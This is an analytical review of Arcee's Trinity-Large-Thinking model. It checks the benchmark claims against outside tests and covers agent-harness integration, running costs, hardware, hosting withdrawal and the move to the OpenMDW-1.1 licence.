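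Agent scores vary between runs even when nothing else changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, did not eliminate the variation. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that this range applies only to similar tasks and models. Trinity's 12.4-point deficit on SWE-bench Verified is about twice the top of the range. Its 2.6-point lead on Tau2-Telecom is near the bottom of the range, and that test has less than a quarter as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

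### What the headline numbers left out

Above its table, Arcee advertises "state-of-the-art agentic performance" and gives three numbers: 94.7% on Tau2, 91.9% on PinchBench and 98.2% on LiveCodeBench.

The first is the score for the telecom part alone. Tau2 also has an airline part, where Trinity scored 88.0%, and a retail part with 115 tasks, for which Arcee gives no score. Other papers, such as *MAD-OPD*, report the average of all three. Arcee had little reason to leave out the airline score, because Trinity's average across the two parts in Arcee's table is 91.4%, the highest of the five models, whereas on telecom alone it comes third, behind GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5.

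Arcee reports a score of 98.2 for Trinity on LiveCodeBench, a test made up mostly of programming contest problems, but the table has no row for it. Arcee doesn't name the version of the test or give another model's score. A high score is plausible, because contest programming resembles contest mathematics, where Trinity also does well. But GLM-5's score on Tau2-Telecom is also 98.2, so a copying error is possible. Even if the score is correct, it is weak evidence of how well Trinity repairs real software, where it came last.

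Trinity scored 52.3 on IFBench, about 20 points below the three Chinese models, which scored between 70.2 and 75.7. VentureBeat calls Trinity's result a "near-dead heat" with Opus and takes this as a sign that Arcee had solved the Preview's problems with following instructions, but the two scores are close because Opus also does poorly on this test.

VentureBeat also printed a table comparing Trinity with American open models, which Arcee's own table leaves out, but it is too unreliable to use. It mixes different tests in the same row. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has an IFBench score in the PinchBench row and a score on MMLU, an older and easier test, in the MMLU-Pro row. The PinchBench row also lists Google's Gemma 4 at 93.3%, exactly the same as Opus. If that were right, an open model released in the same week would have beaten Trinity on Arcee's favourite benchmark, yet the article does not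 mention it.

### Does agent work make up for the weaker rows?

Atkins wrote that Arcee focused on the qualities that matter when agents are in use, such as staying coherent over many turns, following instructions under constraints and "using tools without getting sloppy". There is a good case for prioritizing these over general knowledge, because an agent with a search tool can look up a fact it never learned, but one malformed call can ruin the whole job. On this view, Trinity's lower score on MMLU-Pro matters little to someone who wants help with email and bookings. Its lower score on GPQA Diamond matters somewhat more, because those questions also require reasoning that a search can't replace.

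Trinity's results on agent tests are more mixed than The Decoder suggested when it summarised them as strong, with weaker results on general tests. Trinity does well on PinchBench and Tau2, but Opus is clearly ahead on SWE-bench Verified and the Berkeley test, which also measure tool use. On the Berkeley test, which comes closest to measuring sloppy tool calls directly, Trinity ranks fourth of the five models.

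Arcee defends Trinity's coding results by saying it never expected to build the best open coding model. That explains the SWE-bench Verified score, but the score is still relevant to agents because this test probably requires a model to keep track of a long sequence of actions more than any other in the table. Even PinchBench includes some coding, with tasks to write a weather script and to call an online service using settings from a file. Part of Trinity's deficit may be due to the harness, since Arcee had trained the Preview on recorded sessions from OpenCode, a fuller coding agent. Testing Trinity in OpenCode could show how much.

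Trinity's results on instruction following, one of the three strengths Atkins named, are mixed. It came last on IFBench, which suggests it could have trouble when an agent's output has to meet an exact format. But it did well on Tau2, which also tests whether a model follows rules, in this case a company policy that applies throughout a conversation. A low IFBench score evidently doesn't prevent a model from being a good agent, since Opus scored almost the same as Trinity on IFBench but has the best scores in the table on SWE-bench Verified, PinchBench and the Berkeley test.

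Reliability is harder to judge, because Arcee gives only average success rates. Someone who leaves an agent running cares whether it succeeds every time. Barres and colleagues measure this with pass^k, which counts a task only if the model solves it in all $k$ attempts. If a model had an 88% chance of solving each task and the attempts were independent, it would succeed in all four of its attempts at a task only 60% of the time. In practice the figure is usually higher, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

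Even the strongest models can score much lower when they have to pass every attempt. On Claw-Eval, another test based on OpenClaw, the KAT-Coder report gives Opus 4.6 an average score of 79.3 but only 66.3 for passing all three attempts. GLM-5's scores are 73.0 and 57.7. Arcee's table has no comparable figure for Trinity, although consistency was Arcee's main promise.

The tests that favour Trinity are also much shorter than the work Arcee built it for. Tau2's telecom tasks require between four and five actions on average, and never more than 12. Atkins had named sessions with a hundred tool calls as Arcee's next major challenge, and neither Tau2 nor PinchBench has tasks close to that length.

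## Checking the scores against outside tests and actual use

Few outsiders have published tests of Trinity-Large-Thinking. The most useful results come from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies that test language models. Artificial Analysis got scores close to Arcee's on the same tests, so Arcee seems to have reported its scores honestly. But Trinity does much worse on some tests that Arcee left out, including a test of agent work in which it solved less than a third as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

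### Where outside scores agree with Arcee's

Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026), a directory entry from May, lists Artificial Analysis's results for Trinity, which differ from Arcee's by amounts that chance could explain. Trinity scored 75.2% on GPQA Diamond, about two questions below the score in Arcee's table, and 56.3% on IFBench, four points above Arcee's. Its 90.1% on Tau2 falls between Arcee's scores for the airline and telecom parts.

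Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an Intelligence Index, on which Trinity scored 31.9. That put it 52nd in a June list from MEO Advisors. Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model with about 2% as many parameters, ranked higher. So did two American open models, gpt-oss-120B with 33.3 and Gemma 4 31B with 39.2. Atkins had called Trinity the strongest open model from outside China "on many axes", but it was not the strongest on this index of general ability.

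A model built for agents could still do better on the agent tests within the index. Design for Online gives Trinity a sub-score of 56.4 for agent work and 27.2 for coding, which fits Arcee's priorities. But the two sub-scores come from different tests, and the agent tests may be easier.

By autumn, Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* listed Trinity with an index score of 11, from version 4.3.2 of the index. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions can differ because the tests changed, so this score doesn't mean the model got worse.

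One of the ten tests in version 4.3.2 measures whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly instead of guessing, which Arcee's table doesn't cover. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It penalises wrong guesses, and its hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 45 and declines 15 has an accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 75% (45 out of 60). This matters for agents because one that detects a gap in its knowledge can run a search, while one that guesses may send an email or change a file based on false information.

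### Terminal-Bench

The most informative outside result is from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* results page, last updated in June. The test has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer. One task is to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on unseen reviews. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every check.

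Trinity solved 16 tasks and came 61st of 67 models. The table compares it with the models from Arcee's own table, two later Claude models and two American open models. The last column shows the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Score (%) | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 416,000 | $0.88 | $1.26 |
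| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.5 | 450,000 | $0.98 | $1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 377,000 | $1.14 | $1.95 |
| GLM-5 | 49.4 | 545,000 | $0.25 | $0.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 47.2 | 1,070,000 | $0.07 | $0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.4 | 790,000 | $0.14 | $0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.3 | 294,000 | Not published | Not published |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.1 | 847,000 | $0.13 | $0.68 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 18.0 | 2,700,000 | $0.33 | $1.84 |

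The 40-point gap between Trinity and Opus 4.6 is about six standard errors, so it is not due to chance. The result also undermines the claim that Trinity does similar work for 96% less money. Trinity used seven times as many tokens as Opus 4.6, which reduced the saving to 71% per attempt. Because most of its attempts failed, the saving per solved task was only about 6%. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 solved tasks for less money than Trinity did. Even this comparison favors Trinity, because it assumes that the user can spot failed attempts at no cost and that the model could solve the harder tasks with enough attempts.

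Part of Trinity's poor result may come from the harness. Trinity is 22 to 31 points behind the three Chinese models here, compared with 8 to 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, where it also worked by typing commands. Vals AI used a harness called Terminus 2, which expects each reply as JSON and makes the model try again if the JSON is missing or invalid. Arcee had moved Trinity's tool calls from JSON to a format with tags, so Trinity may have wasted many steps on malformed replies, which would also help explain the number of tokens. But the tasks are also more varied than bug fixes, and Trinity may just be worse at unfamiliar work. A test in a harness that uses Trinity's own format could settle this.

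Trinity did better on Vals AI's general index, which combines several tests. According to Vals AI's *Trinity Large Thinking*, it scored 42.6% in April and ranked 35th of 40 models. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking)* gives Opus 65.9% and third place. Trinity cost $0.14 per test and Opus $0.89, a saving of 84%. Dividing each model's cost by its score, as in the table above, reduces the saving to about 76%. Trinity is therefore much cheaper than Opus on some kinds of work, but it scored 23 points lower and was slightly slower, averaging 380 seconds per test compared with 335 for Opus.

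Vals AI ran the model at a temperature of 0.3, below the 0.45 to 0.6 that Arcee AI recommends. A temperature in that range might add a few points, but it is unlikely to close gaps of this size.

### PinchBench after the launch

PinchBench expanded before anyone had confirmed Trinity's second place. A guide to the benchmark by the GitHub user zhangshuibai reproduces the top ten from May, after the expansion. Opus 4.7 led with a best score of 91.6, and GPT-5.4 was tenth with 86.0. Trinity was not on the list, although its old score of 91.9 would have put it first. Either nobody had run it on the new tasks, or it had scored below 86.0.

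The ranking on the same list depends heavily on the use of best scores. Opus 4.7 averaged 73.7, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 averaged 88.7 with a best score of 89.5. Someone who wants an agent to work every time would choose MiMo, but a comparison of best scores, like Arcee's, would place it below Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6, which Trinity had nearly matched in April, had fallen to a best score of 88.9 and an average of 71.0, which put it sixth.

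Kilo sells access to the models that PinchBench ranks, and it promoted Trinity's launch on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, citing the model's second place and the 96% saving. Kilo's promotion is therefore not independent support for Arcee's claims, though there is no sign that Kilo's commercial interest affected the scores, and anyone can inspect the grading code.

### Running a company for a year

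Arcee's main promise was that Trinity stays coherent over long jobs. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this than anything in Arcee's table. It has a model run a simulated startup for one year, over hundreds of turns. The company starts with $200,000, and the score is the money it has left at the end.

The model chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and has to cover a payroll that rises with every completed contract. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who offer good fees but increase the work once the model has accepted. The model can recognise these clients only from repeated failures. It sees only the latest 20 turns of its history, so it has to list the clients to avoid in notes that the harness shows it every turn.

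Arcee AI's Hugging Face page lists a score of 32,667 for Trinity on the "Medium" setting. If that setting also starts with $200,000, Trinity lost 84% of its money. He et al. did not test Trinity and used the default setting, so their results are only loosely comparable. In their tests, Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million. Trinity's result is bad but not unusual, since seven of the 12 models they tested ended with less than they started with.

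The result is still evidence against a model sold for long-running work. Trinity's long context window doesn't help on this test because the harness removes old turns, but that should not have put Trinity at a particular disadvantage, since Arcee itself advises developers who must shorten a conversation to remove whole old turns. He and colleagues found that use of the notes was the best predictor of success. If Trinity failed because it made too little use of them, a developer could probably improve its results by having the harness record important facts automatically.

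A smaller test offers evidence on whether the extra post-training made Trinity a better agent than the Preview. Nick Lothian, a developer who maintains a 25-task test of agents that query databases, reported on Hacker News that Trinity-Large-Thinking solved 16 tasks. The Preview had solved 17, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved 23. Lothian suggested that the two Trinity models were probably the same, but this is clearly wrong because the new one does much better on AIME25.

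With only 25 tasks, the standard error of the gap between the two Trinity models is about 13 points, so the new model could be considerably better even though it scored one task lower. But this seems to be the only published agent test of both models, and it does not support Atkins's statement that the new one is far better at using tools. The gap to the Qwen model is seven tasks, or about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

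### What the usage figures show

Arcee's models attracted users. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors and so has an interest in the project's success, writes that the Preview served 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months, or about 56 billion a day. The Preview was also the fourth most-used model worldwide in OpenRouter's OpenClaw collection. In less than three weeks, Trinity-Large-Thinking generated 55.2 billion tokens on Kilo Code, Kilo's coding agent, and 25.6 billion on OpenClaw.

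These numbers are weak evidence of quality. The Preview was free, so developers could give it work they would not have paid for, and a few automated agents running all day can produce very large totals. Users may also tolerate failures in a free model that they would not accept in a paid one. Trinity-Large-Thinking was not free, but it was cheap enough that many people could try it without first checking that it was good.

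Token counts also make inefficient models look popular, because a model that fails, repeats a step and rereads a long conversation adds to its total each time. At the rate Vals AI measured on Terminal-Bench, 55.2 billion tokens would cover only about 20,000 attempts, for which Opus 4.6 would have needed about 7.7 billion. Vals AI's count must consist largely of input, which is cheaper, because 2.7 million output tokens per attempt would cost $2.43 at Arcee's price, not $0.33. If NVIDIA's figures count only output, they represent more work than this estimate suggests.

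The traffic shows that developers wanted a cheap open model for agents, because even when the model was free, they had to choose it over the alternatives, connect it to a harness and trust it with a task. Two months of heavy use also suggests that some of them came back after their first attempts. The traffic doesn't show how many would have paid, or how many stayed once better models were available.

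Hugging Face counted 3,978 downloads of Trinity-Large-Thinking in a month, according to a September copy of the model's page. This differs from the number of users, because one company can download the weights once and serve thousands of people, while an automated system may download them again every time it starts a new server. Downloads were likely to be few, since the weights take up about 800 GB at 16 bits per parameter and few people own a machine that can run them. Most users probably reached the model through a paid service.

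### How far Claude has moved

Opus 4.6 was a demanding comparison when Arcee chose it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Opus 4.6 led the index after its February release. By early June, Anthropic had released two successors, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 solved about 62 of the 89 tasks, ten more than Opus 4.6 and nearly four times as many as Trinity. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index where Trinity scored 31.9, Opus 4.7 scored 57.3 and Opus 4.8 61.4.

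By December 2026, Anthropic's public models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. That autumn, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had placed Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon together at the top. No published test seems to include both Trinity and Fable 5.2, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. Testers have been replacing their benchmarks quickly. Vals AI stopped running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on new models because the best models had become too good at it, and in early November only 15 of the 87 models that Raschka had matched to Artificial Analysis pages had a score on the newest version of its index. Buyers who want to compare Trinity with a current Claude model will probably have to run both on their own tasks.

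## Running the model in an agent loop and working out the cost

Trinity-Large-Thinking keeps no memory between requests, so a harness has to send it the whole conversation at every step. That includes the model's earlier reasoning traces, which a harness written for another model may discard. If they are missing, a job can end early without an error message. The traces make every later step more expensive, but while Arcee sold the model, it was still far cheaper than Opus 4.6 for most jobs. Since autumn 2026, anyone who wants to use it has probably had to run it on their own or rented machines.

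### The loop, step by step

Arcee AI gives sample code for the customer who wants to cancel a subscription. The job takes three requests to the model:

1. The harness sends the customer's message, a one-line instruction to act as a helpful customer service agent, and descriptions of the lookup and cancellation functions.
2. The model returns a reasoning trace and a call to the lookup function, with the customer's email address filled in.
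3. The harness runs the function, which returns the customer number C2001, a name, the plan and its status.
4. The harness adds the model's whole message to the conversation, including the trace. It then adds the result, labelled with the ID of the call that produced it.
5. The harness sends the longer conversation back. The model calls the cancellation function with C2001, and the harness runs it and adds the new message and result in the same way.
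6. On the third request, the model tells the customer that the cancellation succeeded. Its message contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

The code works as a demonstration but needs changes before it can run a real agent. It allows only 1,000 tokens per response, and a reasoning trace can easily be longer. If the limit cuts off the trace before the model has written its tool call, the harness finds no call and stops as if the job were finished. The code also doesn't limit the number of steps, so a model that kept repeating a failed call would keep adding to the bill.

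### Why the reasoning has to go back

The server returns each trace separately from the rest of the output, in a field called `reasoning_content`. When the harness sends that field back, the chat template, which turns the list of messages into a single text, puts the markers around the trace again, so the model receives its earlier reasoning in the same form it generated.

A trace often contains information that appears nowhere else. In the subscription example, the model could easily work out without the trace why its first call looked up a customer, because the customer's message makes the reason clear. But thirty steps into fixing a bug, it may not be able to work out which explanations it has already ruled out.

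Missing traces can also break the format of the next tool call. Arcee AI's *Reasoning Traces* describes responses in which the list of tool calls is empty and the call appears as raw tagged text inside the reasoning field. Without the traces, the model appears in the conversation to go straight to a tool call at every step. It probably imitates that pattern and starts writing a call before closing its reasoning block. The server treats everything before the closing marker as reasoning, so it never extracts the call.

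The sample code handles this the same way as a finished job. The harness finds no tool call and stops, leaving the customer's subscription in place. A harness should search the reasoning for function tags whenever the list of calls is empty. If it finds any, it should restore the missing traces in the earlier messages and request the step again. Running the misplaced call directly would get past that one step but leave the history incomplete.

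Arcee AI gives no figures for how often this happens. Simple tasks may work without the traces, so a test with two or three tool calls could easily miss the problem.

Other reasoning models have the same requirement. Mistral AI warns that its models perform worse when developers drop the trace between turns. Xiaomi MiMo's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* describes a stricter rule, where the service rejects a conversation if a message with a tool call lacks its trace. That seems better for developers, because they find out about the mistake immediately.

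The harness must also send the trace back under a field name that the server reads. Arcee's own service accepted both `reasoning_content` and `reasoning`, but some versions of vLLM read only `reasoning`, so vLLM's *Trinity-Large-Thinking Usage Guide* tells users to use that name. Arcee's sample code uses `reasoning_content`, so it may lose every trace on a developer's own server. A developer can check by sending the same conversation with and without the traces and comparing the input token counts that the server reports. If the counts are the same, the server is ignoring the traces. OpenRouter returned the trace in a third field, `reasoning_details`, which the harness had to send back unchanged.

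### Other settings

vLLM needs three options to handle the model's output: `--reasoning-parser deepseek_r1`, `--enable-auto-tool-choice` and `--tool-call-parser qwen3_coder`. Without them, the reasoning and the tool calls appear as plain text in the visible reply, and the harness has nothing to run. The short start command at the top of the Hugging Face page leaves out all three.

When the model only calls a function, its visible text may come back as null. The harness should replace null with an empty string, because Arcee AI says that sending null back can lead to malformed output later in some integrations. This may be because some templates turn null into the word "None", which then appears in the conversation as the model's own output. Arcee's sample code, however, passes null back unchanged.

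Arcee AI recommends a temperature of 0.45 to 0.6. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability of choosing it. If one token is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is four times as likely at 0.5. Arcee also recommends limiting the choice to the 50 most likely tokens (top-k 50), then to the smallest group of those whose probabilities add up to 95% (top-p 0.95).

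The sample loop uses a temperature of 0, which is outside the recommended range. This makes an agent's behaviour easier to reproduce, but reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves at 0, so the recommended range is a safer start.

A very long job may outgrow the context window. Arcee AI advises removing whole old turns instead of stripping the reasoning from recent ones. A tool call and its result should be removed together, because the model can't interpret a result without its call. Removing a turn also removes any facts in it, so it is safer to copy those the model still needs into a note first. If the harness deleted the lookup in the subscription example, the model would no longer have the customer number it needs to cancel the subscription.

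### What machine it takes

The reseller haimaker.ai lists the exact number of parameters as 398,635,286,016. The weights therefore take up 797 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 399 GB at 8 bits and 199 GB at 4 bits. vLLM lists requirements of 955 GB at 16 bits and 239 GB at 4 bits, about 20% more than the weights alone, presumably for working memory.

The standard setup in vLLM's *arcee-ai/Trinity-Large-Thinking* is a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, each with 141 GB of memory, for a total of 1,128 GB. Dell lists the model as compatible with its XE9680, a server of this kind. The 16-bit weights leave about 330 GB free. A conversation of 262,144 tokens needs about 17 GB for its keys and values, so at most 19 such conversations would fit at once, and fewer in practice. Eight of the older H100s have only 640 GB, which is too little for the 16-bit weights but enough for an 8-bit version.

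At 4 bits, two H200s would be enough, but Arcee's published benchmark scores do not show how much quality a 4-bit version would lose. A desktop computer with 256 GB of ordinary memory could in principle hold the 4-bit version too, but it would have to read about 6.4 GB of weights for each token. At a memory speed of 100 GB per second, it could write at most about 15 tokens per second, so a job with 40,000 tokens of output would take at least 43 minutes. The software catalogue Enterprise DNA lists Artificial Analysis's measurement of 369 tokens per second for the hosted model, which would write the same output in less than two minutes.

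### 512,000 tokens or 262,144?

Arcee AI's Hugging Face page gives the context window as 512K, but OpenRouter and Vercel, two marketplaces for access to models, both listed 262K. Arcee AI's *Trinity Family* lists "512k tokens (hosted at 128k)", so Arcee's own service offered a quarter of the advertised length.

OpenRouter's lower limit of 262,144 tokens matches the longest sequences Arcee trained the model on. The published evidence for 512K is a good score on a retrieval test. Someone who runs the model themselves can try longer inputs, which need relatively little extra memory. Anyone planning an agent should assume the lower limit, and test longer inputs on their own work before relying on them.

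The context window has to hold both the conversation and the model's response. Vercel also limits each response to 80,000 tokens, including the reasoning. For developers who run the model on their own server, Arcee AI suggests starting with a lower maximum and raising it if responses get cut off, because vLLM reserves more memory at startup when the maximum is higher.

### The price of a whole job

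Atkins based the 96% claim on the price of output tokens alone. But an agent usually uses far more input tokens than output tokens, because the harness keeps resending the same conversation.

Take a job with 25 requests. The first contains 4,000 tokens of instructions, function descriptions and the user's message. Each step adds 3,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 1,600 and a tool returns 1,400. The last request then has 76,000 tokens. Over the whole job, the model writes 40,000 tokens and reads

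$$25 \times 4{,}000 + (0 + 1 + \dots + 24) \times 3{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Only 76,000 of these million input tokens are new, and the other 924,000 are repeats. With caching, a service can store the keys and values it has already calculated for the repeated tokens and charge less for those tokens.

By August, according to Arcee AI's *Arcee Open Models API* (2026), Trinity cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. modelcompare.dev lists $0.06 for cached input on OpenRouter. Anthropic's list prices for Opus 4.6 were $5 for input and $25 for output, with $6.25 for input that it stored in the cache and $0.50 for input that it read from there. Without caching, the job costs $0.25 + $0.032 = $0.28 with Trinity and $5 + $1 = $6 with Opus. With caching, Trinity costs

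$$0.076 \times \$0.25 + 0.924 \times \$0.06 + 0.04 \times \$0.80 \approx \$0.11$$

and Opus costs $1.94. Caching therefore saves more than half of the cost with either model.

Reasoning costs more than the listed output price because the harness has to send each trace back with every later request. The user pays for the trace once as output and then, in this example, an average of 12 more times as input. A million tokens of reasoning would therefore cost $0.80 + 12 × $0.25 = $3.80 without caching, or about $1.70 with caching, which is about twice the listed price.

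Failed attempts also raise the cost. The table adds these effects one at a time, and its last two rows divide the cost per attempt by the model's success rate. The rates are 63.2% for Trinity and 75.6% for Opus on SWE-bench Verified, and 18.0% and 58.4% on Terminal-Bench.

| What the comparison includes | Trinity | Opus 4.6 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens only | $0.03 | $1.00 | 97% |
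| The whole job, without caching | $0.28 | $6.00 | 95% |
| The whole job, with caching | $0.11 | $1.94 | 95% |
| With caching, if Trinity writes twice as much | $0.17 | $1.94 | 91% |
| The same, per job completed at SWE-bench Verified success rates | $0.28 | $2.56 | 89% |
| The same, per job completed at Terminal-Bench success rates | $0.97 | $3.32 | 71% |

The claimed 96% saving is therefore roughly right for a whole job if both models use similar numbers of tokens and usually succeed. Input prices and caching hardly change it. The saving shrinks when Trinity generates more tokens or fails more often. Both happened in Vals AI's Terminal-Bench runs, where the saving per solved task almost disappeared.

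Like Vals AI's figures, these leave out the cost of checking each attempt, which matters when a person has to read the result. With the token use in the last two rows, Opus becomes cheaper once checking costs more than about $8.80 per attempt at SWE-bench Verified success rates, or $0.61 at Terminal-Bench success rates. At $60 an hour, those amounts cover nearly nine minutes and about 37 seconds of a person's time. Trinity was a bargain for work that a program can check or that it nearly always gets right, but it could easily cost more than Opus for hard jobs that people have to check.

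Some jobs can't be repeated. If an agent cancels the wrong customer's subscription, that mistake is a bigger problem than the cost of a second attempt.

How a harness manages the conversation also affects the bill. A cache works only as long as the beginning of the conversation stays the same, so deleting old turns means paying the full input price again for much of what is left. Deleting many turns occasionally is cheaper than deleting one at every step. Caches also expire, often within minutes, so running an agent once an hour to check for email may cost the full input price every time.

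Even Arcee's own service offered a cheaper model than Trinity for this kind of work. Without caching, the same job would have cost about $0.15 in August with DeepSeek V4 Flash, roughly half as much as with Trinity.

### Who still hosts it

Enterprise DNA, which collects OpenRouter's data, reports that Trinity-Large-Thinking left OpenRouter but describes the retirement as unconfirmed. According to its data, OpenRouter planned to end access on 26 October 2026 and last listed the model on 18 October. OpenRouter still offered the model in late September and does not seem to have published a removal notice.

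Judging by its own pages, Arcee AI has very likely withdrawn the model. By late November, it had marked the model "Not Hosted", along with Nano and Mini. Its *Pricing* page listed six models that month, all versions of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek.

Few people were using Trinity on OpenRouter by then. From 19 September to 26 October, it processed between 47.5 million and 427 million tokens a day, less than 1% of the average for the free Preview in its first two months. Enterprise DNA counted about 2,800 requests on the last day but only 341 tool calls, so most of the remaining use was apparently not agent work. Arcee may have stopped hosting the model because of low demand, but it has not given a reason.

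The position at two other services is unclear:

- LLMReference's *Trinity-Large-Thinking on Vercel AI Gateway* reports that Vercel retired the model on 2 November. Vercel's own page still showed prices and no retirement notice in late November. Vercel passes requests on to other companies, so if Arcee was the only one behind this listing, requests should now fail.
- DigitalOcean's *Available Foundation Models for Inference* included the model in April. On 3 December, DigitalOcean still named "Arcee Trinity Large" in a summary of its suppliers, but its tables of available models had no entry for it. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* does not list it among the retired models either. A customer could find out by sending a request, because a retired model returns a "404 Model not found" error.

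In early December, it was unclear whether any company still sold access to the model by the token, but companies still rent out machines that can run it. Vultr, a cloud provider, has a guide to running it on Nvidia B200 processors with a total of 1,440 GB of memory, which is enough for the 16-bit weights and dozens of long conversations.

### What the withdrawal means for users

The model behaves as before for anyone who already runs the weights on their own server, and no supplier can replace it with a newer version or raise its price per token. But they have to keep a working copy of vLLM and fix any problems without Arcee's hosted service to compare against.

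Customers of the hosted service had less assurance of continued access. Arcee AI's *Deprecation Policy* promises 30 days' notice of deprecation for widely adopted models, but typically only "up to 5 business days" for others. It also promises that released models will remain available on Hugging Face, so former customers can still download the weights, which would take just under two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Keeping a copy would protect anyone who depends on the model if the weights were later removed.

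Paying for the server is the harder part. Suppose an H200 rents for $3 an hour, so a server with eight costs $24 an hour. At the prices above, a customer running 100 of the example jobs a day would have paid about $320 a month for the hosted model with caching. Renting the server around the clock would cost about $17,000 a month. The customer would have to run about 5,400 jobs a day to match the hosted price per job. The 4-bit version on two H200s would still cost about $4,300 a month.

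Most small customers will therefore switch to another model. In November, Arcee AI sold GLM-5.3 Flash for $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, it would do the example job for about 40% less than Trinity without caching, if it used the same number of tokens. But a new model may make different mistakes and need different instructions, so the customer would have to test the agent again. If a model is withdrawn, open weights mainly help users who already have a suitable server, or enough work to justify renting one.

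## Checking the licence, the training data and the safety record before adopting it

Anyone who wants to use Trinity-Large-Thinking now probably has to download the weights and accept their licence, which is generous. Arcee changed the licence two months after the release, but the change matters mainly to companies that might sue over copyright. The training data and the model's safety are harder to judge because Arcee has published much less about them.

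### From Apache 2.0 to OpenMDW-1.1

Arcee released the model under Apache 2.0, a common software licence. At the end of May 2026, it moved the whole Trinity family, including the compressed versions, to OpenMDW-1.1 (Open Model, Data and Weights), a licence from the Linux Foundation. Both licences let anyone run the model commercially, fine-tune it, train other models on its output and sell the results, without paying Arcee or publishing their changes.

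Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* says the reason for the switch is that Apache 2.0 suits code but leaves developers to work out how it applies to weights, settings, documentation and data. The concern is fair, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights at all, and in Europe a separate database right might apply. OpenMDW-1.1 grants every relevant kind of right at once, so users don't need to know which right protects which file.

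| | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | The licensed "work", with software in mind | Everything the developer supplies under the licence, including weights, code, documentation and any data |
| Rights granted | Copyright and patent | Copyright, patent, database and trade secret |
| Duties when passing on copies | Include the licence, keep existing notices, include the text of any NOTICE file, mark changed files | Include the licence, keep existing notices |
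| The model's output | Not mentioned | No restrictions or obligations |
| Lawsuits that end rights | Patent suits claiming that the work infringes | Patent or copyright suits claiming that the material infringes |
| Rights lost | Patent licence only | All rights under the licence |

The lighter duties make it slightly easier for companies to pass on fine-tuned versions. The rule on outputs mostly adds clarity for Trinity, since Apache 2.0 places no conditions on outputs either, though PyTorch, whose foundation helped develop the first version of OpenMDW, describes the rule as a major innovation. The rule binds only the model's provider, so if Trinity reproduces someone else's code, the owner of that code can still sue whoever uses it.

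### Losing the licence by suing

The change shown in the last two rows of the table could hurt a user. For example, a newspaper publisher might use Trinity to sort readers' emails, then conclude that Arcee trained the model on its articles. Under OpenMDW-1.1, the publisher would lose its right to use the model if it sued Arcee, claiming that the weights infringe its copyright. Under Apache 2.0, it could sue and keep using the model.

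The Linux Foundation added copyright suits to this clause in version 1.1. This was the only substantive change from version 1.0, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the foundation's request for the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence. The Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, and lawyers and developers discuss new licences on its public mailing list.

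Within an hour, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, objected in the same *For Approval* thread that a developer who sues over a model would also lose the rights to any Python code supplied with it (Fontana, 2026). He was thinking of open-source programmers who believe that AI companies misused their work in training, and who would have to give up related code to bring a claim.

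Dolan replied that nobody should use a licence while arguing in court that the licensed material is unlawful. Several approved licences already end all of a user's rights after a patent suit, and publishers of models are more likely to face copyright claims than patent claims. Dolan added that a suit over a particular output doesn't trigger the clause unless it also claims that the model itself infringes. Users who sue in response to a corresponding suit against them keep their rights, and people who don't use the model have no rights under the licence to lose.

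There are precedents for losing every right, but they don't settle whether copyright suits should have that effect. The clause applies to far more potential plaintiffs than a patent clause does, because almost every company with a website owns copyrighted text and few own patents that a language model might infringe. It also covers anyone who voluntarily participates in a suit, and it is unclear whether this includes a company that doesn't opt out of a class action. Fontana's point about code matters less for Trinity because vLLM, the program Arcee recommends for running it, has its own licence, so the serious loss would be the right to use the weights.

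Most buyers will never bring such a suit and can ignore the clause, but a publisher, record company or software firm should ask its lawyers about it before adopting the model.

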